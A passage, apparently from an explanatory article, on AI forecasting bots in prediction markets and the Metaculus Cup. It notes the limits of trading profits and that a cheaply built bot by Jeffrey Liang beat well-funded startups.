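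His company's bot also finished outside the top five in the cup, behind FutureSearch's, so the more accurate bot that summer was not the one associated with the larger fortune. But the amounts at stake, the choice of markets and the number of bets differed too much for a fair comparison. A record of both the forecasts and trades of many systems over several years would be much better evidence than a few success stories from their owners.

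Even genuine profits of this kind soon reach a limit. The trader told Astral Codex Ten that he could not multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. These competitors may not need much capital. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he built it in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than \$15 million between them.
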